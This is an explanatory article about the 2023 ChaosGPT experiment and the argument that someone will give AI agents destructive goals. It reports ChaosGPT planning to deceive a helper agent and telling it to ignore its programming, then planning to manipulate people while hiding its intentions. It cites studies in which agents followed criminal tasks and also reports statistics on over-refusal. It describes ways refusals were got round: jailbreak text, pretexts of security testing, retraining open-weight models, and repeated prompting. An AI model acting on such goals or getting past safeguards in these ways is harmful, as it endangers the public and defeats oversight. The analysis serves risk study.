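# The ChaosGPT argument: someone will deliberately give AI agents destructive goals

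## What ChaosGPT was and what it did

The ChaosGPT argument holds that once capable AI agents are available to everyone, somebody will deliberately give one a catastrophic goal, so safety cannot depend on the good intentions of the people who build them. The name comes from an experiment in April 2023, in which an anonymous user told an AI agent, ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity and put a recording of the attempt on YouTube. The agent ran some web searches and posted on Twitter (now X), but commentators still took the experiment as a warning, as did *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey of the ways AI could cause harm on a very large scale. The argument has no standard form, but it depends on three claims: that someone will try, that the agent will obey, and that it could succeed.

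### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 are both language models. On its own, such a model can write a plan for a conference but cannot book the room, and after replying it does nothing until someone enters another prompt.

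An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it plans and acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that supplies the loop, the memory and the tools. In *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents*, an essay surveying early agents, Weng (2023) noted that a lot of the code in one well-known scaffold just parses the model's replies, turning its sentences into instructions a computer can execute.

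Where the model runs also matters, because a developer can monitor and cut off use of a hosted model, which stays on the developer's servers and is reached through a website or programming interface. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model), run them privately and alter them.

### Auto-GPT's loop

ChaosGPT ran on Auto-GPT, a scaffold that the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, six days before the ChaosGPT video. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* explained that Richards had designed Auto-GPT to develop a business idea and carry it out step by step. It soon became the most popular project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. But when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz looked for things the program had accomplished, in *On AutoGPT*, he found some market research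 and very little else.

Anyone could download the code for free, but it relied on OpenAI's service to work. According to the installation guide in Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, the GitHub project page of Richards's company, users had to open a paid OpenAI account and paste its key into a settings file.

The user then typed in a name for the agent, a description of its role and up to five goals. The software inserted these into a long fixed prompt, which Weng reproduced. The prompt begins with the agent's name and role, followed by instructions to make decisions without asking the user for help and to "pursue simple strategies with no legal complications". It then lists twenty commands, including ones to search Google, read a website, write and delete files, run a Python program, start a second GPT agent and send it messages, post a tweet, do nothing, or declare the task complete. Because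 the model's short-term memory is limited to about 4,000 words, the prompt also includes an instruction to save anything important to a file. Every reply must follow a fixed format, with a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, a criticism of that plan, a short summary for the user, and a command.

Grootendorst, in *Decoding Auto-GPT*, followed the cycle through with an agent whose job was to invent a recipe for vegan chocolate. It runs like this:

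1. The software sends the model the standing prompt, a summary of what has happened so far, and a request to choose the next command. On the first pass nothing has happened yet, and the summary reads only "I was created".
2. The model replies in the fixed form. The recipe agent proposed a web search.
3. The software picks the command out of the reply, runs it and saves the result.
4. It converts the exchange into embeddings, lists of numbers that allow a program to find passages with a similar meaning, and stores them in a database.
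5. It retrieves the stored material, has the model condense it into a new summary, and goes back to the first step.

The model itself carries nothing over from one pass to the next. The scaffold keeps feeding text back to it, which makes it appear to remember and to persist in pursuing a goal.

In its normal setting, the program asked the user for approval before each command. The user could approve one command, approve several at once, or end the session. Continuous mode removed these approval steps, though the user could still stop the program with a keyboard shortcut. Significant Gravitas marked the option with a skull, advised against using it, and warned that the AI might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". The project, now spelled AutoGPT, kept the same warning in its later user guide.

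### The run of 5 April 2023

The video, *ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity*, went up on 5 April 2023, according to the entry *Choasgpt* [sic] in Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture. It lasts roughly 25 minutes and opens with continuous mode switched on and the warning on the screen. The user confirms that they want to proceed.

The role on the screen was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Five goals came next, each with a short gloss, which Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity* (2023) transcribed. In paraphrase they were:

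1. Destroy humanity, which the AI views as a threat to its own survival and to the planet.
2. Establish global dominance by gathering as much power and as many resources as possible.
3. Cause chaos and destruction, for amusement or as an experiment.
4. Control humanity through manipulation, using social media to brainwash followers into carrying out the AI's agenda.
5. Attain immortality, meaning continued existence, replication and evolution.

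These glosses explain much of what the agent did next. Its instructions already contained the contempt for people, the pleasure in destruction and even the idea of working through social media, so the appearance of these themes in its output was not a sign that the model had become hostile by itself.

In its first reply, which Futurism quoted, the agent wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans. It planned to search Google for "most destructive weapons", analyse the results and write an article about them, then work out how to fit the weapons into its long-term planning. Under "criticism", it noted that it would need help from other GPT systems. The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear weapon that the Soviet Union tested in 1961 and the most powerful bomb ever detonated. The agent took no step towards obtaining a weapon. Instead,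 it planned to tweet about the bomb "to attract followers who are interested in destructive weapons", according to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023).

Later in the run, ChaosGPT used a command to start a second agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, and asked it to do more research on deadly weapons. The second agent declined, replying that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT then produced a plan to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. The second agent still refused, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

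According to The Decoder, the agent turned to Twitter after reasoning that it needed more power before it could have such a weapon, and that manipulating people within the law was the best way to get that power. The legal condition, odd in a plan to exterminate humanity, probably came from Auto-GPT's standing prompt, which still included an instruction to avoid legal complications. In another step, quoted by IFLScience, the agent gave Twitter's 300 million active users as a reason for choosing it.

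Two tweets appeared that morning, fifteen minutes apart. One was about the Tsar Bomba and what would happen "if I got my hands on one". The other described human beings as "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and announced a commitment to eliminating them. It is not certain how much the person behind the account was involved in posting them. The version of Auto-GPT's standing prompt that Weng printed includes a command for sending tweets, but the list of tools that Futurism quoted from the video covers only browsing, files, other agents and running code.

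A second video, *ChaosGPT: Hidden Message*, followed within days. Vice's *AI Tasked With ‘Destroying Humanity’ Now ‘Working on Control Over Humanity’* reported that the agent had changed its priorities. The agent now wrote that destroying humanity might take power and resources it did not have, and proposed to start with a more achievable goal, control through manipulation. It planned to analyse the comments on its earlier tweets, reply in ways that promoted its cause, and research techniques for influencing people, all while concealing its true intentions. The account then tweeted that "the masses are easily swayed", with the hashtags #Domination and #Control. On 9 April it replied to individual users, telling one that humanity was doomed and promising another a reward under its future rule.

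### The audience

When Vice first reported on the experiment, on 7 April, the agent's only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. By Vice's second report, which quotes the replies of 9 April, the account had around 2,600 followers. IFLScience later reported more than 7,000. The first video had passed 105,000 views when Inquirer Technology wrote about it on 12 April, and Know Your Meme reported over 119,000 views in its first week.

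Individual tweets drew more attention than the follower count would suggest. In about a week, the tweet about eliminating humanity got about 112,000 views and 422 likes, and the one about the Tsar Bomba got 34,000 views and 162 likes. Much of this attention probably came from press coverage rather than skill in persuasion, since the account had almost no followers until the first articles appeared. View counts also don't measure whether the tweets persuaded anyone. The agent's goals called for followers who would act on its behalf, and none of the reports describes a person who did.

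The creator stayed anonymous. Inquirer Technology supposed that the person had wondered whether ChatGPT could destroy humanity, but it didn't quote the creator saying so, and Vice, Futurism and The Decoder printed no explanation from the creator. Judging from the videos, the run may have been a joke, a stunt for views, or an attempt to alarm people into taking the danger seriously.

### What the press confused

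Several outlets misdescribed the system. Outlook Business wrote of "OpenAI's Auto-GPT", and so did BGR's *AI Bot Tweets Out Plan To 'Eliminate' Humanity*, which also credited OpenAI with protections built into it. Auto-GPT was Richards's independent project. OpenAI supplied the model it called on, along with any refusals that model had learned. IFLScience wrongly presented Auto-GPT as a language model. Inquirer Technology called ChaosGPT a "malicious GPT variant", which suggests that somebody had retrained a model to be malicious, but the reports describe no retraining. Vice and The Decoder say that the creator modified Auto-GPT but don't specify how, and the standard program already supported everything they recount: a name, a role, five goals, continuous mode and a helper agent.

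Accounts also disagree about which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder names GPT-3.5, while Outlook Business names GPT-4, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also describes it as a GPT-4 agent. The confusion is understandable because Richards advertised Auto-GPT as an attempt to make GPT-4 fully autonomous, but the program used GPT-3.5 for its helpers and had a GPT-3.5-only mode for people without access to GPT-4. Many users, including Mowshowitz, lacked that access in April 2023. The Decoder's version is therefore plausible, but the coverage doesn't confirm it. If it is right, the run did not show what the best public model of the time would have done with the same five goals.

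Vice called the video a look at the state of "open-source AI", but only the scaffold was open, and this confusion matters most to the argument. Anyone could copy Auto-GPT, change it and run it at home. The video's own description, as Know Your Meme reports it, stated that ChaosGPT used OpenAI's official programming interface, so every thought, plan and tweet came from a model on a server that OpenAI controlled, through an account that OpenAI could have closed. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from that interface altogether in October 2026. Users of Auto-GPT were already looking for a way to avoid depending on OpenAI in 2023. After the technology company Meta released Llama 2, an open-weight model, in July of that year, Grootendorst expected and hoped that models running on people's own machines would soon be reliable enough to replace the hosted one.

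## Why someone would try

With wide access added, the three claims behind the ChaosGPT argument become four premises:

1. Very many people will have access to capable AI agents.
2. At least one of those people will give an agent a catastrophic goal.
3. The agent will pursue that goal instead of refusing it.
4. An agent that pursues such a goal could achieve it, despite the defences in its way.

The conclusion is that developers' good intentions are not enough to keep the world safe. Even if a company wants only to help people and builds an agent that does exactly what its users ask, a malicious user could use it to cause a catastrophe.

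The experiment bears most directly on the claim that someone will try, because somebody typed the instruction within a week of Auto-GPT's release.

### What commentators took from ChaosGPT

The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, presented ChaosGPT in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* as an example of the unilateralist's curse. When many actors can each take a step alone, the least cautious one decides whether it happens. If someone builds AIs capable of severe harm, the center wrote, "it only takes one person to ask it to cause that harm".

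The curse can affect people who mean well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the same organisation, illustrates it with a research team that publishes a biological AI model in the hope of saving lives. Even if every other team thinks the release too dangerous, their restraint makes no difference once one team goes ahead. A user who wants destruction isn't misjudging the risks in this way, but everyone else's restraint doesn't stop that user either.

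Mowshowitz predicted that however stupid an instruction would be to give to a self-directed agent, it would be one of the first things somebody tried, and that person would make it worse on purpose. To people who ask why an AI would want to destroy humanity, he answered that "humans are going to tell it to do that". In the post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, the researcher Seth Herd blamed "some clever chucklehead" for ChaosGPT and expected that anyone would soon be able to start an agent to manage their social media or to try to end the world.

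*How Rogue AIs may Arise*, by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the pioneers of modern AI, gives the fullest account of motive. Its section on "genocidal humans" lists anger over injustice; hatred that grows out of racism, conspiracy theories or cults; sociopathy; and psychotic episodes. Bengio argues that such people have done limited harm so far because they are somewhat rare and individuals generally lack the means to cause a catastrophe. A publicly available recipe for a dangerous AI would give them the means, even if they remained just as rare. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* cites ChaosGPT to illustrate that a person could simply tell an AI to destroy humanity, "as a joke for now".

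Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside also expect trouble from people whose livelihoods AI has destroyed, people who grow attached to chatbots and demand autonomy for them, and people who want AI developed as fast as possible. They quote the AI scientist Richard Sutton's view that "succession to AI is inevitable". These groups might release an AI from human control, but that is different from ordering one to kill. Someone who welcomes AI as humanity's successor may expect the handover to go well, so such views are poor evidence that somebody will ask an AI to cause destruction.

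### The apocalyptic residual

The reasoning predates language-model agents. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom hypothesises that the urn holds at least one.

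Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough for a bomb. Secrecy fails because other physicists work out the same thing, and governments can't confiscate all the glass and metal. "Nihilists, extortionists, revanchists" and people who only want to see what would happen destroy many cities. Bostrom attributes it to luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

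Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even at high cost to themselves. A technology creates a "Type-1 vulnerability" if it is so destructive and so easy to use that these people make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. The vulnerability exists only while states can't reliably stop small groups from acting and the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems. Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

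Civilisation can be vulnerable even to incidents that are hard to cause, if a single one would do enough damage. ChaosGPT could destroy nothing, but creating it took little more than five sentences of English and an OpenAI account. The ChaosGPT argument is that such agents will become more destructive and stay just as easy to create.

### How few people it would take

Suppose that N people have access to a capable agent over some period, and that each has the same small probability p of giving it a catastrophic goal. The probability that a particular person does not try is 1 − p. If people decide independently, the probability that nobody tries is (1 − p)^N, and the probability of at least one attempt is:

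1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 100 million users has a one in ten million chance of trying, the expected number of attempts is ten and the probability of at least one is about 99.995%. If access is limited to 100,000 users, the expected number falls to 0.01 and the probability to about 1%.

Bengio says that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall probability of catastrophe by almost as much. That is true when attempts are already unlikely, but in the example the probability of an attempt falls only about a hundredfold, because ten people were ready to try before the restriction and any one of them would have been enough. If p were one in 100,000, the same restriction would still leave a 63% chance of an attempt.

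The formula depends on people deciding independently, and they don't. A viral video prompts imitators, so attempts are likely to cluster. For a given average rate, clustering lowers the chance that anyone tries and raises the chance of many attempts at once. Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose p is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in ten billion. Among 100 million users, the chance of at least one attempt is then about 50%, while putting the average of the two rates into the formula gives over 99%. The near-certainty in the first example therefore comes partly from treating p as known.

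Restrictions also exclude some kinds of people more than others. A background check might exclude dangerous users first, which would make it more effective than excluding the same number of people at random. A high price or a technical obstacle might deter casual users but not determined ones.

### Bengio's formula

An attempt is only one step towards a catastrophe. Bengio's FAQ includes a poll in which he asks experts to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that society and regulation do not change in any relevant way:

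- **P_A**: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI, one that outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks, at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **P_B**: if so, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- **P_C**: if such an AI is possible, someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong goal of self-preservation.
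- **P_D**: if either of those things happens, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The approximate risk is then:

P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D)

The middle term is the probability that at least one of the two routes, malice or error, opens. The last is the probability that defences fail. The numbers below are illustrative and not Bengio's.

| Case | P_A | P_B | P_C | P_D | Risk |
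|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 9.5% |
| Malicious instruction much less likely | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5.5% |
| Malice and error both much less likely | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.9% |
| Stronger defences | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.98 | about 1% |

On these numbers, the estimate depends far more on defence than on malice. Raising the reliability of defences from 80% to 98% cuts the risk tenfold, because they fail a tenth as often. Cutting the chance of a malicious instruction from 90% to 10% reduces the risk by less than half, because error could still cause the same harm. If there were no chance of error (P_C = 0), the same cut in malice would reduce the risk ninefold, from 9% to 1%.

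The formula also doesn't distinguish between one malicious instruction and a thousand, but the number of people who try matters even when it is almost certain that someone will. If ten people each make one attempt, and defences have an independent 98% chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%, compared with 2% for a single attempt.

### Evidence about people with destructive aims

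If one person in ten million would sincerely tell an AI to cause a catastrophe, that would be roughly 800 of the world's about eight billion people. No one has measured the actual rate, so the evidence has to come from what violent people have done by other means and, more recently, with chatbots.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* opens its discussion of malicious use with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. According to the paper, the attack killed 13 people, seriously injured 5,800, and was meant to bring about the end of the world. The cult did preach an apocalypse, but its leaders also hoped to disrupt a police raid they were expecting, so the attack was not simply an attempt at extinction. Aum shows that an organised group with apocalyptic beliefs can recruit chemists, make a weapon and use it on strangers,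 but such groups are rare.

The same paper gives a much larger figure, citing sociopaths and psychopaths, around 3% of the population, as an example of a sizable group that may want to use AI to cause harm. This is weak evidence of how many people would want humanity to end. People who are indifferent to others' suffering can still want money, status and a long life, all of which require a functioning society. Three per cent of the world's population is about 240 million people, so if even one in a thousand of them sought mass death, there would be 240,000 people seeking it. The argument doesn't need a figure anywhere near 3%, which is 300,000 times larger than a p of one in ten million.

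Recent attacks are more informative because the attackers had access to AI. The attack with the closest motive to extinctionism was the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. According to the affidavit summarised in the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, believed that people should not be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. He killed himself, injured numerous others and destroyed the building. Records from an AI chat application show that he had researched in January how to make powerful explosions with ammonium nitrate and fuel. The affidavit also alleges that a man who shared his views had sent him about 180 pounds of ammonium nitrate. Bartkus objected to human existence in general, but he attacked one building, with a human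 accomplice, and used AI to look up information.

Other attackers had narrower aims. Matthew Livelsberger, who set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, reportedly used ChatGPT in his planning (Counter Extremism Project, *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*). *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that a group aligned with Al Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. In February 2026 eight people died in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacker had discussed guns with ChatGPT, according to *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (The Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI had blocked the attacker's account eight months earlier but had not alerted the police, according to the Czech news report *S plánováním útoků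 pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (Novinky.cz).

In October 2026 the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, counted at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 (*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*). Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors extremists' use of technology, also counts mass violence without a terrorist motive. Its total, as relayed by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention forum, is more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. In these cases AI assisted the people involved, but the deaths might have happened without it. Analysts at GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, wrote that none of the cases public at the time appeared to involve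 a capability that was hard to get by other means.

Whether someone will try depends more on people's willingness than on how much the AI helped, and these cases strongly suggest that violent people will use capable agents. They are weaker evidence that someone will give an agent a catastrophic goal. Bartkus, Livelsberger and the attackers in New Delhi and Tumbler Ridge struck particular places, and the reports describe them consulting a chatbot, not directing an agent to pursue the goal for them. The number of people who would ask an AI to end humanity must be much smaller than the number who would ask for help with a bomb.

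### Jokes, tests and sincere attempts

ChaosGPT may have been a joke, and if so it belongs in a different category from Palm Springs. Tests are also a separate category. In *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, Meyer (November 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had gotten ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan such attacks. The investigators didn't want to carry out the attacks, so counting these exchanges as malicious attempts would inflate p, though they are evidence about whether AI systems obey.

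The user's motive strongly affects what they do next. A joker is likely to lose interest when the agent refuses or gets stuck, and can stop it if something alarming happens. A tester can cut off the agent's access to the outside world. Someone who means it will rephrase the request, look for a less restricted model, and supply money, accounts and physical help. Jokes should also become rarer as agents become more dangerous, because most people who would tell a harmless program to destroy humanity would not give that order to one that might succeed. The ChaosGPT video is therefore a poor guide to how many people would give the same order to a capable agent.

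An agent receives the same words whether or not the user is joking. A joke stays harmless only if the agent is too weak to carry it out or the user stops it in time, and a user who has switched off approval for each step has one less chance to stop it. The user also has to know what the agent can do. Bengio notes that people may fail to realise that a system is unsafe, or may knowingly take excessive risks. His example is the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The people Bostrom describes who just want to see what would happen take the same kind of risk, and they may outnumber those who want the worst outcome.

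Mowshowitz nevertheless favoured experiments with weak agents. He argued that people were going to turn language models into agents anyway, so it was better to start early and learn at each stage how much damage was possible than to face highly capable agents all at once.

### Well-meant goals

Some observers of the experiment thought malicious goals were less of a worry than well-meant ones. By one recollection, users first asked the new agents to plan a party, then to make them rich, then to do what was best for humanity, and only about three days later to destroy it. More people made the benevolent requests. A powerful agent that pursued such a goal too literally, or treated people as obstacles to it, could do as much harm as one ordered to kill. Mowshowitz made this point alongside his remarks on ChaosGPT, with examples ranging from ending world hunger to delivering coffee at eight every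 morning, no matter what.

Destructive goals could be more dangerous overall than ordinary ones, even though fewer people give them to agents. An agent with a benevolent goal has to go badly wrong before it causes a catastrophe, while one with a destructive goal only has to do what it was told. Even with a million well-meant requests for every destructive one, the destructive requests would add more to the total risk if each were over a million times as likely to end in disaster.

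The risks from malice and error add together, as Bengio's formula shows. In the illustrative figures, reducing malice alone left a risk of 5.5%, and reducing error as well lowered it to 1.9%. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers an AI catastrophe as likely to result from human instruction as from reasons inherent to the AI.

Reducing agents' mistakes may also do nothing to stop people who want to cause harm. In a later addition to *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, Herd wrote that the biggest advantage of language-model agents is their training to follow instructions as people intend them. If he is right, an agent asked to bring about world peace is less likely to misunderstand and massacre people. But the same training doesn't protect against a user who wants a massacre, unless the agent has also learned to refuse.

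## Whether the agent would obey, and what open weights change

A model that refuses to help with a massacre is disobeying its user. Developers therefore have to train models both to do what the user means and to stop when the user means harm, and these aims conflict. When AI safety researchers discuss power-seeking, they usually mean a tendency that emerges in a system because its training went wrong. ChaosGPT's focus on weapons and followers looked similar, but it came from the user's instructions.

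In the ChaosGPT run, the main agent accepted its goals, but the helper agent refused to research weapons. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* states that the project "bypassed the AI's safety filters", but press accounts of the video don't describe a bypass. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the main agent's steps were web searches and tweets, which gave the model little to refuse, while the helper was asked directly about deadly weapons.

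### Goals that people can read

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that agents built on language models, including Auto-GPT, are safer than other kinds of AI. Older systems learn a goal from a mathematical reward and may learn the wrong one. A language agent gets its goal in a sentence and keeps its plans and memories as text, so people can read what it is trying to do and stop it. They start from an earlier estimate of a 10% chance that humanity loses control of advanced AI with catastrophic results, and calculate that language agents could lower it to 1.9%, or to about 0.05% on bolder assumptions.

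Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explicitly leave out catastrophes that people cause on purpose, and the agent features they discuss matter differently in those cases. ChaosGPT's goals were readable, but the person reading them was the one who wanted destruction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having a second model grade each plan for danger and block the dangerous ones. This would help if someone other than the user controlled the check, which depends largely on where the model runs.

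### Hosted and downloaded models

If a user gives a hosted model a destructive goal, the model may refuse because of its training. If it doesn't, a filter (often a separate AI model) may detect dangerous material in the request or the reply and block it. If the filter also fails, the company can look for suspicious patterns in its records, close the account and alert the police.

If each of these three layers stopped 90% of malicious projects and failed independently, only one project in a thousand would get through. In practice their failures overlap, because a disguise that gets past the model's training may also fool the filter. Bans have limits too. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account eight months before the shooting.

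In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly thirty organisations. By Anthropic's estimate the agent did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a few decision points, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The operators got past the model's refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic's monitoring detected the activity in September, and the company closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations. It could do this only because the attack ran through its own servers.

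*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, explains why these defences don't carry over to open-weight models. Users can retrain a model until it no longer refuses. They can run it without a filter, and nobody else sees what they ask. They can also download it anonymously, so there is no account to close. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models, already hosts thousands of versions of advanced models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025.

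Developers also can't take back a model once people have downloaded it. If a hosted model turns out to have a dangerous flaw, the company can fix it for everyone at once. But Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that nobody can make users of a downloaded model install an improved version, and that malicious users have a good reason not to.

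Developers can still decide what the model learns. If they leave dangerous virology out of the training data, a user who removes the refusals gets a model that will help but knows less about viruses. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a LessWrong post from 2025, guesses that such measures might cut the risk of bioterrorism by only a factor of two or three, because a determined user could put the material back. These measures offer less protection against an agent like ChaosGPT, which relied on planning, searching and writing messages. A developer can't remove those abilities without making the agent useless to everyone else.

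ChaosGPT ran on a hosted model, but hosting alone did not stop the instruction, and the user could still run the agent again for the second video. OpenAI may have seen no reason to act against a program that read about a bomb and posted on Twitter. The experiment is not evidence about open weights in particular. Anyone who uses it to argue against releasing them must also claim that a host would have intervened if the agent had been dangerous. The espionage case is better evidence for that claim.

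Today the same experiment would not need a company to host the model. OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, runs as a personal assistant on people's own computers. *ANCHOR* (Song and Qi, 2026), a study of how agents respond to criminal requests, tested OpenClaw with open-weight models such as GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-235B. In that setup, a user can alter both the scaffold and the model.

### How often agents accept harmful goals

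Chatbots usually refuse violent requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared models from several companies and found that the models declined about 95% of requests involving violent crime.

A model with a high refusal rate can't necessarily tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97% of them, including 92% of the benign ones, while DeepSeek R1 refused none. Framing the same prompts differently raised Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate from under 1% to 87%. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) across 21 models between how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it helps with harmful ones. Making a model more cautious in general may therefore annoy honest users without stopping malicious ones.

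Those tests concern conversations. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first broad tests of agents. It included 110 plainly malicious tasks in 11 categories, among them fraud, cybercrime and terrorism, and each task required two to eight tools. In one task, the agent had to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. The tools were simulated, so the agent sent no real emails, and the score depended on both whether it refused and whether it completed the steps.

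When simply asked, GPT-4o refused about half the tasks and Mistral Large 2 almost none. When the researchers added a jailbreak, a standard piece of text designed to get past refusals, most models complied. The jailbreak did not make them less competent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% on the tasks it no longer refused, the same as on harmless versions.

Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model, refused 88.3% of the direct requests, more than any other model in the test. Mistral Large 2 also had open weights. How readily a model refuses at release depends on how its developer trained it, and an open-weight model can be stricter than a hosted one. But anyone with the necessary skill can make a strict open-weight model compliant.

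Song and Qi based their tasks on crimes described in US court records. They first tested eight models with direct requests to carry out 300 tasks. They then tested the models on 30 of those tasks with an AI system playing a malicious user, which planned the crime in stages and tried again whenever the agent refused. The table compares their results with those from 2024.

| Model | Year of test | Refused when asked directly | Refused under attack |
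|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 85.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2026 | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 62% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2026 | 100% | 0% |

The last column doesn't show that models became weaker between 2024 and 2026, because the two tests used different attacks. The user sent one message in the earlier test but could send dozens in the later one. Rewording alone lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's figure only to 81%. Getting it to comply took about 20 exchanges on average, compared with four or five for the open-weight models.

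That persistence would deter most people who were only joking. It would also produce a long series of refused requests that a hosting company could notice, but in the experiment no company was watching the account or closing it. The zeros in the table therefore measure how well refusals hold up by themselves, which is close to the situation of someone running an unaltered open-weight model at home. For hosted models, the zeros probably overstate a malicious user's chances.

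Song and Qi used an altered open-weight model to help get past the safeguards of hosted ones. They retrained the model, Qwen3-235B, to play the criminal. Without that retraining, it refused to plan the crimes in all ten cases they tried.

Agents that complied often did more than the user had asked. One, told to arrange a secure money transfer, built a whole cryptocurrency payment system. The study is good evidence about agents' willingness but much weaker evidence about whether they would succeed, because another model simulated the email, databases and cloud services, and AI judges estimated how much harm the results could do. In two GPT-5.2 runs, a judge mistook compliance for refusal because the agent had described covert surveillance as "facility security".

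Most of these tasks were ordinary crimes. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?*, came closer to ChaosGPT's instruction. They had ten models continue 2,138 passages, half in Chinese and half in English, in which an AI resents humans and is about to describe what it will do. In the malicious condition, they told the model in its standing instructions that humans were its enemies and its goal was to destroy humanity. In the benign condition, they told it to be loyal to humans.

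Another model scored the continuations for hostility and for how practical their threats were. With the malicious instructions, every model scored very high on hostility, and those better at reasoning tended to produce more practical threats. Even when the models were told to be loyal, their average scores ranged from 12 to 66 out of 100 for hostility and from 2 to 40 for practicality. In a separate test, models choosing between imaginary tools that protected people and ones that destroyed them strongly tended to pick the destructive ones.

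This is alarming to read, but Cui and colleagues chose the format because it gets round safeguards, so it doesn't measure how often a model would refuse if someone typed ChaosGPT's goals into an ordinary agent. A model continuing a villain's speech may also just be writing fiction, as a novelist would. The results show that a model that normally refuses can still be capable of writing such plans, which matters most where users can remove the refusals.

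### Whether to release the weights

In 2023, Seger and colleagues concluded that some highly capable models, likely to arrive soon, would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. Openness tends to help defenders of ordinary software because many people can find and repair faults. Seger and colleagues expected this to work less well for AI, since a model's flaws take researchers a long time to find and are often hard to fix. They wanted developers to test what a model could do after it had been altered, release models in stages, and give researchers supervised access. Governments could enforce these measures through liability law and licences.

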